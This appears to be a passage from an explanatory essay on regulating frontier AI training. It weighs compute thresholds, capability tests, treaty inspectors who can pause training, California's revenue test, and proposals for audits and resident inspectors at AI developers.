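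Al Ramiah and colleagues don't want capability tests to replace the ceiling, because tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. Testing a finished model may also come too late if nobody can prove that its developer has deleted it. The treaty partly avoids this problem by letting inspectors examine models during approved runs and pause training if they see worrying abilities. Testing after training is less of a problem for a reporting threshold, which is meant to make models safer, not to prevent them from being built.

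Regulating the developer would make it pointless to trim a training run, because the company would have the same duties whatever method it used. Under a reporting threshold, that removes most of the extra risk from switching methods. California's revenue test is a small step in this direction, but a company has no duties until it also crosses the FLOP line. Barnett suggests outside audits and resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. These measures would be expensive and intrusive, and a company might move risky work to a smaller affiliate. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, since a company as small as Z.ai can release a model only months behind the American leaders.
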